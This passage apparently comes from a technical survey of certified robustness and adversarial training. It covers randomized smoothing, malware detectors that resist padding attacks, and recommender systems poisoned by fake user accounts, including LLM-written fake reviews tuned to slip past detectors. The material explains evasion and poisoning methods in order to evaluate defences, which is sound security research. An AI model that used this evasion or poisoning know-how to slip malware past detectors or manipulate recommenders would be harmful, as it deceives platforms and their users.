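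The proof covers only the stated perturbation set. When the attacker found two more harmless features, the toy detector's certificate remained true, but the file still evaded detection. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict is stable, so the verdict may still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different verdict, regardless of which verdict is right. A detector can therefore certify a disguised malicious file as benign if it already classifies the file that way, and a detector that calls every file benign can certify all of them.

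Researchers test on labelled data and report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies. But an operator who receives a new file doesn't know its label, so a certificate for that file is no evidence that it is harmless. Cullen and colleagues suggest that today's certificates may be closer to "security theater" than to security, which is a fair warning about certificates for incoming files. Certified accuracy is still useful to a defender before deployment, as a minimum level of performance on similar files if attackers stay within the stated changes. Cullen and colleagues also advise hiding certificates from untrusted users, because an attacker who sees one learns which nearby inputs are not worth trying.

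### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify large models because it works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of an input and adds noise to every pixel of each copy, drawing each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the system returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much protection this gives. If there are two classes and the winning label has probability p, no change with a straight-line size below

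R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is 0.64.

To see why, consider an altered input. Its noisy copies form a cloud that is shifted from the original cloud but overlaps it. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original copies, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. After a change of size s, the winning label keeps a share of

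Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ)

of this classifier's votes, where Φ converts standard deviations back into shares. Every other classifier keeps at least as many. The table shows this minimum for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5.

| Size of the change | Smallest possible vote for the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 81% |
| 0.4 | 68% |
| 0.6 | 53% |
| 0.64 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

The real classifier might be the one with the flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more than p.

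Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network either, so the system estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the winning label, p is at least 0.87 with 99.9 percent confidence, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies do, the radius is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, and each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds.

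An answer without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an answer took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12 percent of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system decline, even within the certified radius, through changes that split the vote almost evenly. A malware detector could treat files with close votes as suspicious, though this would cause more false alarms.

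*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops certificates without random sampling, objects to smoothing because certifying each image takes thousands of runs of the model and because a small share of certificates, typically below 0.1 percent, may be false. It argues that even this share is unacceptable where security is critical. Needing this much computation is a serious drawback for a detector that checks millions of files, but the risk of false certificates seems minor. In the example with 90,000 votes, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from 0.632 to 0.628. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy depended little on the chosen confidence level.

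Noise also makes images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images to limit the loss of accuracy, but it still fell as σ rose. These are their results on ImageNet, with the best σ for each radius.

| Certified radius | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 49 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57 | 37 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57 | 19 | 0.50 |
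| 3.0 | 44 | 12 | 1.00 |

Certified accuracy can be well below the robustness measured under actual attacks. In a test on network intrusion detectors, *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that measured robustness exceeded certified accuracy on every dataset, by up to 30 percentage points. The certificate is conservative, which explains part of the gap. The test method probably also contributed, because it used attacks designed against a substitute model and counted only inputs that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

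### Certificates for inputs with many numbers

A radius of 1.0 on ImageNet is small compared with the changes allowed in the RobustBench tests. A change of that size could alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels. The RobustBench tests let an attacker change all 150,528 numbers in an image by 4 levels. The straight-line size of that change is about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

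*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) explains that if an attacker can change all d numbers in an input, a certificate of radius R covers changes of at most R/√d to each. For R = 1.0 on ImageNet, this limit is about two thirds of the smallest brightness change that an ordinary digital image can record.

Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that for a wide class of noise distributions, the largest certifiable change per pixel shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if the change per pixel is fixed, the noise has to grow with d until it obscures the image. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All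 Shapes and Sizes* (2020), no smoothing method can avoid the limit if it uses only the probability of a correct vote. One method that uses more information about the classifier was 100 times slower.

Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer for images. A larger version of the same image tolerates more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the noise level σ can increase with image size. The features of a program do not necessarily share information in this way.

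### Deleting bytes at random

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) measures changes to a program by edit distance, the number of single bytes an attacker has to insert, delete or replace, because a byte can't change by a fraction such as 0.3 and inserting one byte moves every byte after it. The system makes many copies of a program, deletes each byte in each copy with probability q, runs a detector on what is left of each copy, and classifies the program by a vote over the results.

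Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. In a share q^r of the copies, the random deletions remove all r of them, and those copies are the same as if there had been no attack. If the winning verdict originally had a share p of the votes, it therefore keeps at least

p − 1 + q^r

and the verdict is safe while this is at least one half. Huang and colleagues prove that the same formula covers insertions, deletions and any mixture of the three. With q = 0.995 and a unanimous vote, it certifies changes of up to 138 bytes. With p = 0.9 it certifies 101.

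They tested the method on MalConv, the detector that reads raw bytes, with two collections of Windows programs. Without smoothing, MalConv was 98.9 percent accurate on both.

| Collection | Bytes deleted (%) | Accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 90 | 97.1 | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99 | 98.1 | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 |
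| VTFeed | 97 | 92.1 | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99 | 86.9 | 68 |

Even with only one byte in 200 left, the detector correctly classified and certified 91 percent of Sleipnir2 files against changes of up to 128 bytes, using about a thousand runs of the model per file. On VTFeed, however, certifying files against changes of even 68 bytes reduced accuracy by 12 points.

Huang and colleagues argue that 128 bytes is a meaningful amount. When they ran a published set of hand-written detection rules on some VTFeed files, 83 percent of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could defeat most of those rules with an edit of that size. But attacks on learned detectors usually change thousands of bytes, according to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024). The median radius of 137 bytes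 is only about 0.06 percent of a file.

The defender can increase the certified radius for malware by requiring fewer votes to classify a file as malicious. At a deletion rate of 99.5 percent, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without changing accuracy. By the formula, about one vote in twenty is then enough to flag a file. The radius for benign files shrinks, but this matters little because their authors have no reason to make them look malicious.

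Smoothing also helped somewhat outside the certified range. Huang and colleagues ran six published attacks with no limit on the number of edits, and four of them succeeded least often against the smoothed detector. The success rate fell by 20 percentage points for one attack that no earlier defence had stopped.

### Splitting a program into chunks

To cover larger changes, Gibert and colleagues relied on attackers usually putting their additions in a few places. Their detector cuts a program into chunks of equal length, classifies each one separately, and takes the majority verdict, counting a tie as malicious. Because it can check every chunk instead of sampling, its certificates have no chance of error.

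Suppose a file of 100,000 bytes is split into 200 chunks of 500 bytes, and the detector classifies 130 as malicious and 70 as benign. If an attacker overwrites one continuous stretch of the file, it can touch one more chunk than it would fill, because it may start in the middle of a chunk. Changing 30 votes gives a tie at 100 each, so the verdict is safe against any overwritten stretch of up to 14,500 bytes.

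Insertions would normally shift every later chunk, so Gibert and colleagues first pad each section of the file to a whole number of chunks. Inserted material then forms new chunks and leaves the existing ones unchanged. In the example, 60 new benign chunks would only produce a tie, so the file is safe against 30,000 inserted bytes.

These figures are far larger than 137 bytes, but the certificate depends on where the changes are. Sixteen separate two-byte patches alter only 32 bytes but can touch 32 chunks, which may change the verdict. An attacker who can enlarge the file can also win the vote by inserting 61 benign chunks. Because every chunk counts equally, the detector may miss a small malicious routine inside a large legitimate program even without an attack.

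Other smoothed detectors work on extracted features instead of bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) divide the 2,381 features in EMBER, a standard feature set for Windows programs, into groups of about 50. Their system makes 50 copies of the feature vector, and in each copy it blanks out a fifth of the groups and adds noise to a tenth of the remaining features. It then takes a vote across the copies and calculates a certified radius from the result.

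That radius may not be valid. If an attacker changes one feature, four in five copies still contain its group, and in most of those the changed value has no noise on it. A classifier could switch all of those votes in response to that one value, and the original vote count cannot rule this out. Huang's method can certify changes only because it deletes nearly everything. Giri and colleagues' certificate also applies to feature vectors, whereas a single change to a program can alter features in many groups.

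### Scores that additions cannot lower

When attackers can only add things, a different kind of proof covers additions of any size. The toy detector misses the padded file because its four harmless features have negative weights. The defender could forbid negative weights and set all four to zero.

| Program | Original score | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|
| malicious file, no additions | 3.0 | 3.0 |
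| malicious file, all four additions | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| backup program | −0.3 | 3.0 |

Padding now has no effect, however much the attacker adds and whether or not the defender has seen it before. The detector is *monotone*, meaning that its score never falls when a feature rises. But the backup program has the same suspicious features as the malware, and its harmless features no longer count in its favour, so the detector cannot tell the two apart at any threshold.

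Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off for malware and spam in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. They trained each detector as usual but reset negative weights to zero after every step. Their attackers had complete knowledge of the models and could add unlimited content. The N-gram detector in the table looks for specific six-byte sequences, and the two spam filters used separate collections of e-mail from 2006 and 2007.

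| Detector | Ordinary: accuracy (%) | Ordinary: attacks that succeed (%) | Non-negative: accuracy (%) | Non-negative: attacks that succeed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 94.1 | 95.4 | 89.4 | 0.6 |
| N-gram | 95.5 | 100 | 91.1 | 0 |
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5 | 100 | 82.6 | 0 |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7 | 100 | 93.6 | 0 |

Attackers needed seven good words to get any message past the ordinary 2006 filter and four to get past the ordinary 2007 filter. The non-negative filters were immune to good words, but the 2006 one lost 14 points of accuracy.

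The 0.6 percent for MalConv should have been zero, but the proof assumed that adding to a file could not remove a feature, and here it did. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, so the model had learned to associate padding slightly with malware. When an attacker appended a section, it replaced some of the padding and lowered the score. Random bytes worked as well as carefully chosen ones.

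A design mistake can also cancel the guarantee. Non-negative weights give no protection when a network has one output for each class and decides by comparing them, because an attacker can raise the benign output without changing the malicious one. According to Gibert and colleagues, a non-negative version of MalConv supplied for a public evasion contest had this fault.

Fleshman and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by running an ordinary detector and switching to the monotone one when an attack seems to be under way. This would have the weakness of two-model defences, since an adaptive attacker would try to evade the ordinary detector without triggering the switch.

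### Features that additions cannot lower

The padding problem shows that the proof needs more than a monotone score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) states the full condition for a given list of changes an attacker can make to a program. If none of those changes can lower any feature, and the score never falls when features rise, then no sequence of the changes can turn a malicious verdict into a benign one.

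Many common features fail this test. Even if an attacker can't remove the letter "e" from a program's text, they can lower its percentage by adding other letters, so only a count of the letter would be safe. EMBER contains many percentage-based features.

Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone detector applied to suitably processed features. Requiring monotonicity therefore does not, in principle, exclude any robust detector. The proof is little help in building one, though, because it constructs the features from the scores of a robust detector that the defender must already have.

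For a practical version, they chose 40 features by hand that are hard to lower without the program's source code. These include the number of sections in the file, the number of functions it imports and signs that someone has removed its digital signature. They trained detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 benign Windows programs, and tested them on malware from 550 other families. To measure robustness, they ran eight attacks, each limited to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught. The table gives AUROC and the share of these files still detected after all eight attacks, both in percent.

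| Model | AUROC, 40 features | AUROC, EMBER | Withstood attacks, 40 features | Withstood attacks, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9 | 91.6 | 100 | 82.0 |
| Random forest | 94.6 | 96.2 | 98.5 | 81.0 |
| Boosted trees | 92.3 | 97.5 | 99.0 | 75.0 |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0 | 87.4 | 100 | 71.5 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2 | 92.7 | 100 | 73.5 |

Only the two monotone models with the 40 features have a robustness guarantee, and they are by far the worst at detecting malware. On EMBER, monotone models were no more robust than the others, because the attacks could lower feature values.

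Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest with the 40 features. It has no guarantee, but only three of the 200 files evaded it. This would be a sensible choice for many defenders, though the robustness figures are less certain than they look. Even if none of 200 files evades a detector, the true success rate of those attacks could be as high as 1.5 percent, and an attacker with more than a minute might find better attacks.

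### ERDALT and the attacks it has seen

Choosing features by hand requires an expert and discards a lot of information. Gimenez and colleagues' second method, ERDALT, uses examples of attacks to learn how to combine ordinary features into safer ones.

Windows programs can open files with different functions, and an attacker can replace a call to one function, A, with a call to another, B. This lowers the count of A by 1 and raises the count of B by 1. The sum of the two counts stays the same, so it is a safe feature, while the count of A alone is not. ERDALT's first layer computes weighted sums of this kind, and a monotone network turns them into a score. During training, a penalty pushes the first layer towards sums that no known attack lowers.

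Gimenez and colleagues prove that ERDALT is robust if its training includes every change that an attacker's transformations can make to the features. ERDALT's first layer only adds and multiplies by fixed weights, so the effect of several transformations is the sum of their separate effects, which cannot be negative if none of those effects is. The proof also assumes that only a finite number of such changes exist, which is doubtful for features such as percentages, where the effect of an addition depends on the rest of the file.

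The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can use a transformation that was missing from training. Suppose the attacker learns to replace A with a third function, C, which the sum leaves out. Each replacement then lowers the sum by 1, which can lower the score. ERDALT therefore shares this weakness with adversarial training.

The next table compares defences on EMBER features. All except the unprotected network were trained on the same 1,033 altered programs. Feature selection, a simpler method, drops every feature that any of the known attacks lowered.

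| Defence | Model | AUROC | Withstood attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | neural network | 91.6 | 82.0 |
| ERDALT | neural network | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| ERDALT and adversarial training | neural network | 85.5 | 100 |
| feature selection | random forest | 95.2 | 100 |
| feature selection | monotone boosted trees | 86.7 | 100 |

ERDALT improved on the unprotected network in both columns, but 4 percent of files still got through. A random forest with adversarial training resisted about 95 percent of attacks with an AUROC of 97.6, and simple feature selection with a random forest did better than ERDALT on both measures. ERDALT's advantage is that it can keep features that selection has to drop. It used 94 percent of the features describing a program's readable text, while selection kept 2 percent. All the attacks came from one software package, so the test is weak evidence of how any of these defences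 would cope with unfamiliar transformations.

### Reducing the cost of monotonicity

Monotone detectors may lose accuracy partly because of how they combine features. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) traces part of the problem to adding up evidence, which lets many weak signs outweigh a strong one. The paper's Android detector, MalSets, takes the largest value instead. Suppose two features of a malicious app have the values 3 and 1, and the attacker adds a benign feature with the value −1.5. The sum falls from 4 to 2.5, but the maximum is still 3.

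MalSets uses a general text-embedding model to convert each feature's name into a list of numbers, which a small network turns into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest value among all the app's features, then adds up these maxima with non-negative weights. Adding a feature can't lower any maximum, so only the final weights need to be constrained to keep the sum from falling.

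Using names also lets the detector process features that did not exist during training. Most detectors of this kind check a fixed list, often of 10,000 features, but 85 percent of the distinct features in the test period did not appear in the training year. A short list also makes the backup program's problem common. For 32 percent of malware, a benign app could contain all of the malware's listed features, and a monotone detector would have to score that app at least as high. When all features were used, the figure was 3 percent.

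Herzog and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 and tested on 30 months of later ones, with 400 newly labelled apps each month for retraining. The table compares F1 scores without an attack. These scores are much lower than those in McFadden's earlier table, which covered only the first month after training.

| Design | Ordinary version, F1 | Monotone version, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
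| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 |

None of the five attacks evaded a monotone detector, though each could insert up to 100 pieces of benign code. MalSets can still miss malware, since its F1 of 38.4 implies many errors.

Making MalSets monotone lowered its F1 by a fifth, and whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much malware is altered to evade detection. When the training data contained no altered apps, the strongest attack evaded the ordinary version 96.5 percent of the time. When attackers altered all malware and analysts labelled some of it for monthly retraining, the ordinary version's F1 recovered to 36.7, close to the monotone version's 38.4. The ordinary version's F1 dropped to 30.3 if attackers also kept their apps from being chosen for labelling. A defender who can retrain every month and expects most malware to be unaltered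 would probably do better with the ordinary version.

### Removing suspicious features

Monotone guarantees do not cover an attacker who can remove suspicious features. Suppose the toy file's score of 3.0 comes from three suspicious features that add 1.0 each, and the defender sets the threshold at 1.5. Padding cannot lower the score, but removing two features reduces it to 1.0, and the detector misses the file.

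Gimenez and colleagues note that removing an imported function generally requires the source code. Some criminals rent malware from its developers and never see the code. A guarantee that assumes attackers lack the source code can hold against these criminals, but not against the developers, who can rewrite the program and pass the new version on to every customer.

Attackers can also pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that its real contents appear only when it runs. Malware authors often do this, but Fleshman and colleagues left it out of their threat model. The usual response is to run the program in isolation and extract features from its behaviour, but malware may try to detect that it is being watched. Fleshman and colleagues argue that monotone detectors are still worthwhile because attackers who could once evade detection by adding a few words or bytes now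 have to do harder work. This fits Dalvi and colleagues' view that a defence can succeed by making evasion take more effort than it is worth.

Herzog and colleagues consider the removal of malicious features an open problem. They warn that monotonicity does not prevent poisoning, because an attacker could add malicious features to benign apps in the training data, training the detector to disregard them.

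## Adversarial training of recommenders against fake users

Recommenders learn from their users, and anyone can open an account on most sites, so attackers usually poison recommenders with fake users. Defenders have adopted adversarial training from image classifiers. They usually alter the numbers the model has learned about its users and items, whereas malware defenders alter the training files.

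### The attacker chooses first

In a fake-user attack, the attacker decides what the fake accounts will rate or click. The platform then trains on genuine and fake data together, and the attacker succeeds if the target item reaches many people. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, write this as a problem with two levels. In simplified notation it is

maximise over F: exposure(θ*), where θ* minimises loss(θ, D + F)

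Here D is the genuine data, F is the set of fake profiles and θ contains the vectors the recommender learns. The default setting allows one fake account for every hundred genuine users, and no fake account may have more interactions than the average user.

Researchers usually measure exposure as a hit ratio. This is the share of genuine users who now find the target item among their top recommendations, counting only users who have not yet chosen it. If 100 of 10,000 users already own a product and 99 of the other 9,900 see it in their top 50, its hit ratio is 1 percent.

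The problem takes a lot of computation to solve because of its two levels: each change to the fake profiles leads to a different trained model. Attackers usually have to solve it on a substitute model, trained on whatever data they can collect. An adaptive attacker would train that substitute with the platform's defence switched on, so the defence becomes part of the lower-level problem.

### Promotion without general damage

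In their review *Towards Robust Recommendation*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) judge that attacks on a single item are easier to carry out and more common than attempts to spoil recommendations for everyone.

A successful promotion can leave the platform's usual measures of quality almost unchanged, as in Lam and Riedl's experiment. Suppose a site shows each of 10,000 users a list of 50 items, and an attack gets its product into 1,000 of those lists. The product then fills only 0.2 percent of the recommendation slots, although a tenth of the users see it.

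Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) found the same thing in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. They measured recall, the share of a user's held-out choices that appear in the top 20 recommendations. On Gowalla, a collection of check-ins at physical places, an undefended recommender had a recall of 11.35 percent before attack and between 10.70 and 11.31 percent under four attacks. On Yelp2018, a collection of business data, two of the four attacks slightly raised recall.

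A change that improves a recommender's overall quality can also help attackers. Wang and colleagues compared LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of users and items, with four models that add contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to slightly different versions of the same user or item. Under a simple fake-user attack, the four models kept their overall accuracy, but the attack promoted its target items more successfully than it did on LightGCN. Contrastive learning spreads the vectors out more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to more users. This helps the recommender show people less obvious choices, but it also helps attackers, who tend to promote unpopular items.

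### From fixed rules to written reviews

The earliest fake accounts followed fixed rules, such as rating random or popular items alongside the target item. Cheng and colleagues note that such accounts are easy to produce and work on many kinds of recommender, but are easier to detect because they are uniform. From 2016, researchers treated the choice of ratings as an optimisation problem. From 2019, they also used generative networks, which learn to produce profiles like those of real users.

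These profiles contained only ratings or clicks, while many newer recommenders also learn from written reviews. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, describe a system that produces both. Their earlier version used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, whose reviews were often incoherent or factually wrong. The new one uses more capable models and needs only part of the site's data. During development, it tests its profiles against a stand-in recommender and a stand-in detector, trying to promote the target while avoiding suspicion. Defenders can therefore no longer count on fake accounts to write badly or follow a simple pattern.

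### Adversarial Personalized Ranking

He and colleagues introduced the best-known form of adversarial training for recommenders, Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), in 2018. It builds on an ordinary ranking method that compares an item i that a user chose with an item j that the user did not choose. If u is the user's vector, the loss for this comparison is

−ln σ(u·i − u·j)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen item scores much higher than the other one. APR adds a second term:

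L(Θ) + λ·L(Θ + Δ)

Θ stands for all the user and item vectors, and Δ is the change to them, of size at most ε, that raises the loss most. λ weights the second term. The system first trains in the ordinary way. It then estimates Δ with a single gradient step, calculates both terms and adjusts the vectors to lower their sum.

Joe, the critical film viewer from the earlier example, had the vector (1, 0.5), and *Titanic* had (0.8, −0.2), so their product was 0.7. Suppose Joe chose *Titanic* over a second film with the vector (0.4, 0.2), whose product with Joe's vector is 0.5. *Titanic* is ahead by 0.2, and the loss is 0.60. If each of the three vectors can move by up to 0.1, the worst movement puts the second film ahead by 0.07 and raises the loss to 0.73. Training has to widen the original gap to keep *Titanic* ahead under the worst movement.

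This procedure doesn't create fake accounts or change any clicks. According to Cheng and colleagues, He's team found that adversarial noise harmed an ordinary ranking model more than random noise did. That result shows that the model is sensitive to small disturbances, but a group of fake users may cause a large one.

### Why ε is not a number of accounts

Suppose for simplicity that an item's vector is the average of the vectors of the users who like it. An attacker adds ten fake accounts that like the item and whose vectors average a distance of 2 from the item's. How far the item's vector moves depends on how many genuine users already like it.

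| Genuine users who like the item | Share of fake accounts | Distance the item moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| 5 | 66.7% | 1.33 |

A limit of ε = 0.1 covers the popular item's movement but not that of the other two. The same ten accounts move the least popular item 67 times as far as the most popular one, so no single ε corresponds to ten accounts. The last row applies to attackers who promote obscure products.

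The effect of a change to the vectors also depends on their scale. Doubling every number in every vector would leave a recommender's rankings the same but halve the relative size of a change of 0.1. Penalties on large vectors discourage this kind of growth during training, but ε still doesn't correspond to a fixed number of fake accounts. A guarantee for a stated number of fake users needs a proof that starts from the training data.

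APR also treats every interaction in the training data as genuine. When a fake account gives the target five stars, the second term trains the model to preserve that preference under disturbance. This may be one reason APR sometimes makes the target easier to promote.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) raise a related objection in *LoRec*. The worst Δ is the one that most damages the rankings as a whole, but someone promoting a product usually wants to leave most rankings alone. A model can become more resistant to overall damage without becoming more resistant to this kind of promotion.

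### A theorem about one item

Adversarial training has some theoretical support. Zhang and colleagues (2024) analysed a recommender with a single item, which each user either likes (r = +1) or dislikes (r = −1). Each user's vector u starts as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean r·ū, where ū is a fixed vector, and standard deviation σ in every direction. The item's vector v is the average of r·u over all users. The system predicts that a user likes the item if u·v is positive, and training is designed to make r·(u·v) large for every user.

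They compare one further round of ordinary training with one round of adversarial training, starting from the same model. The adversarial round gives a lower chance of a wrong prediction if

ε < min(|u|, |ū|) / (ηλ)

and |ū| is much larger than σ. Here η is the step size, and the bars denote the length of a vector. The second condition means that users who like the item and users who dislike it are far apart. The same result holds on poisoned data, where the attacker adds fake users whose vectors have a limit on each entry. It shows that adversarial training does better than ordinary training on the same poisoned data, but not that it restores the accuracy the recommender had before the attack.

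The update for a single user shows where the advantage comes from:

- ordinary: u + η·r·v
- adversarial: (1 − ηλε/|u|)·u + η(1 + λ)·r·v

The condition on ε keeps the first bracket positive, so the old vector shrinks without reversing direction. Only the direction of u affects the prediction, so the update's effect depends on how much of v it adds relative to what remains of u. If η = 0.1, λ = 1, |u| = 2 and ε = 0.5, ordinary training adds 0.1 of v and adversarial training adds the equivalent of 0.205. With no disturbance (ε = 0), adversarial training would still add the equivalent of 0.2.

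Nearly all of the gain in this example therefore comes from counting the loss twice, which an operator could also achieve by doubling the step size. The theorem compares equal numbers of training rounds and does not adjust for this double counting. It also measures robustness by the rate of wrong predictions, and with only one item, no product can displace another in a list, so the result is more relevant to attacks that cause general damage than to attacks that promote a product.

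### Different limits for different users

By the theorem, the largest safe ε depends on the length of a user's vector, so a single limit for everyone may be too small for some users and too large for others. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed PamaCF, which multiplies a common limit ρ by a factor for each user. The factor is 0.5 for a user whose vector has average length and 0.73 for one whose vector is twice as long.

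Zhang, Sun and colleagues had another reason to vary the limit. In *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024), they trained recommenders on poisoned Gowalla data and checked every 30 rounds which users had a target item in their top 50 recommendations. Most users never had one, and hardly any had one at every check. Those affected tended to be users whose past choices the model already predicted well, probably because a model that has learned a user's behaviour in detail has also learned the false connections that fake accounts created.

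Vulnerability-aware training (VAT) is meant to apply larger changes to well-predicted users and smaller ones to everyone else. The formula in the paper does the reverse for an ordinary positive loss, probably because of a misprint.

Both studies used the same data and attacks, so their results fit in one table. The random attack fills fake profiles with random items, the bandwagon attack fills them with popular items, and DP and Rev choose the profiles by optimisation. Each attack added one fake account per hundred users and promoted five obscure items. The first four columns of figures give the number of genuine users per 10,000 who had a given target item in their top 50. GraphRfi detects fake accounts. All the defences protect a matrix factorization model.

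| Defence (Gowalla) | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev | Recall without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 14.8 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 24.6 | 11.4 |
| GraphRfi | 15.9 | 15.4 | 17.4 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| APR | 20.1 | 18.4 | 3.4 | 26.1 | 13.1 |
| VAT | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.8 | 10.3 | 13.4 |
| PamaCF | 7.0 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 13.5 |

APR worked well against DP, but the other three attacks reached slightly more users with APR than without a defense. On Gowalla, these increases are within the variation between runs. On MIND, a news-reading dataset, the increase under the random attack was clearer, from 3.2 to 8.3 users per 10,000.

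PamaCF did best on Gowalla in every column. Zhang and colleagues report that, across all their tests, it raised recommendation performance by 13.84 percent and cut attack success by 44.92 percent. The first figure is the average relative gain in recall over the undefended model, with individual gains ranging from 7 to 27 percent. On Gowalla, most of the gain comes from adversarial training in general, since APR alone raised recall from 11.4 to 13.1 percent and PamaCF added only 0.4 points. The second figure compares PamaCF with the best alternative for each attack, which was sometimes no defence. The paper's detailed results give slightly different averages for the cut in attack success, 49.92 percent for the hit ratio and 43.73 percent for a measure that also counts how high the target ranks.

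VAT's corresponding figures are a gain of 12.36 percent in performance and a cut of 21.53 percent in attack success.

The attacks were weak. On Gowalla, which has 29,858 users, the random attack used about 300 fake accounts to put each target item in front of about 44 people, and PamaCF reduced this to about 21. The attacks did better against LightGCN, where Rev reached 71.8 users per 10,000 without a defence and 33.6 with PamaCF, the best defence. An undefended matrix factorization model was harder to manipulate than either, at 24.6. For an operator worried about promotion, the choice of recommender may matter as much as the choice of defence.

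### Giving suspicious accounts less weight

A platform can also try to find the fake accounts and ignore them. But a detector trained on one kind of fake account may miss others, as happened with malware detectors trained on only one kind of attack.

LoRec tries to avoid this by using a language model's general knowledge. It protects sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. For each account, LoRec gives a Llama 2 model the titles and other details of the items in the user's history and asks it to judge how likely the user is to be a fraudster. LoRec then combines the language model's internal representation with information from the recommender to calculate a suspicion score between 0 and 1. To train this part, the researchers simulated fake accounts equal to a tenth of the user base, all made with the bandwagon attack.

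LoRec gradually reduces the influence of accounts that repeatedly look suspicious, rather than deleting them. Each account has points, and accounts with fewer points count less in training. At each update, every account with an above-average suspicion score loses one point, and the accounts below the average share those points equally. If 200 of 1,000 accounts are above the average, each of them loses one point and each of the other 800 gains a quarter of a point. A genuine user who looks odd once can recover at later updates.

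The next table gives results for Amazon video game reviews, again as the number of users per 10,000 who had a given target item in their top 50.

| Defence (Amazon games) | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.9 | 90.4 | 45.8 | 85.8 |
| GraphRfi | 81.9 | 89.5 | 50.6 | 95.0 |
| APR | 37.7 | 75.6 | 44.9 | 36.2 |
| language model only | 30.3 | 23.5 | 31.9 | 43.2 |
| LoRec | 6.8 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

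LoRec reduced the effect of all four attacks by more than three quarters, although its training examples came only from the bandwagon attack. GraphRfi was trained on the same examples and had almost no effect. This is good evidence that LoRec can recognise types of fake accounts that were not in its training examples.

The test does not include an attacker who tries to make fake accounts look genuine to LoRec. Zhang and colleagues prove that LoRec reduces the weight of fake accounts on average, but the proof assumes that most fake accounts score above the overall average and most genuine ones score below it. An attacker who could keep the fake accounts' scores low would break that assumption. In this respect, LoRec is like the second models that failed in the malware tests, since it is one more model for an adaptive attacker to fool.

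### One adaptive test

All three defences faced the same four attacks. The attackers did not know the recommender's design, and in the main experiments they took no account of the defence. MIND, the largest dataset, received the least testing because running Rev on it needed more memory than the researchers' hardware had.

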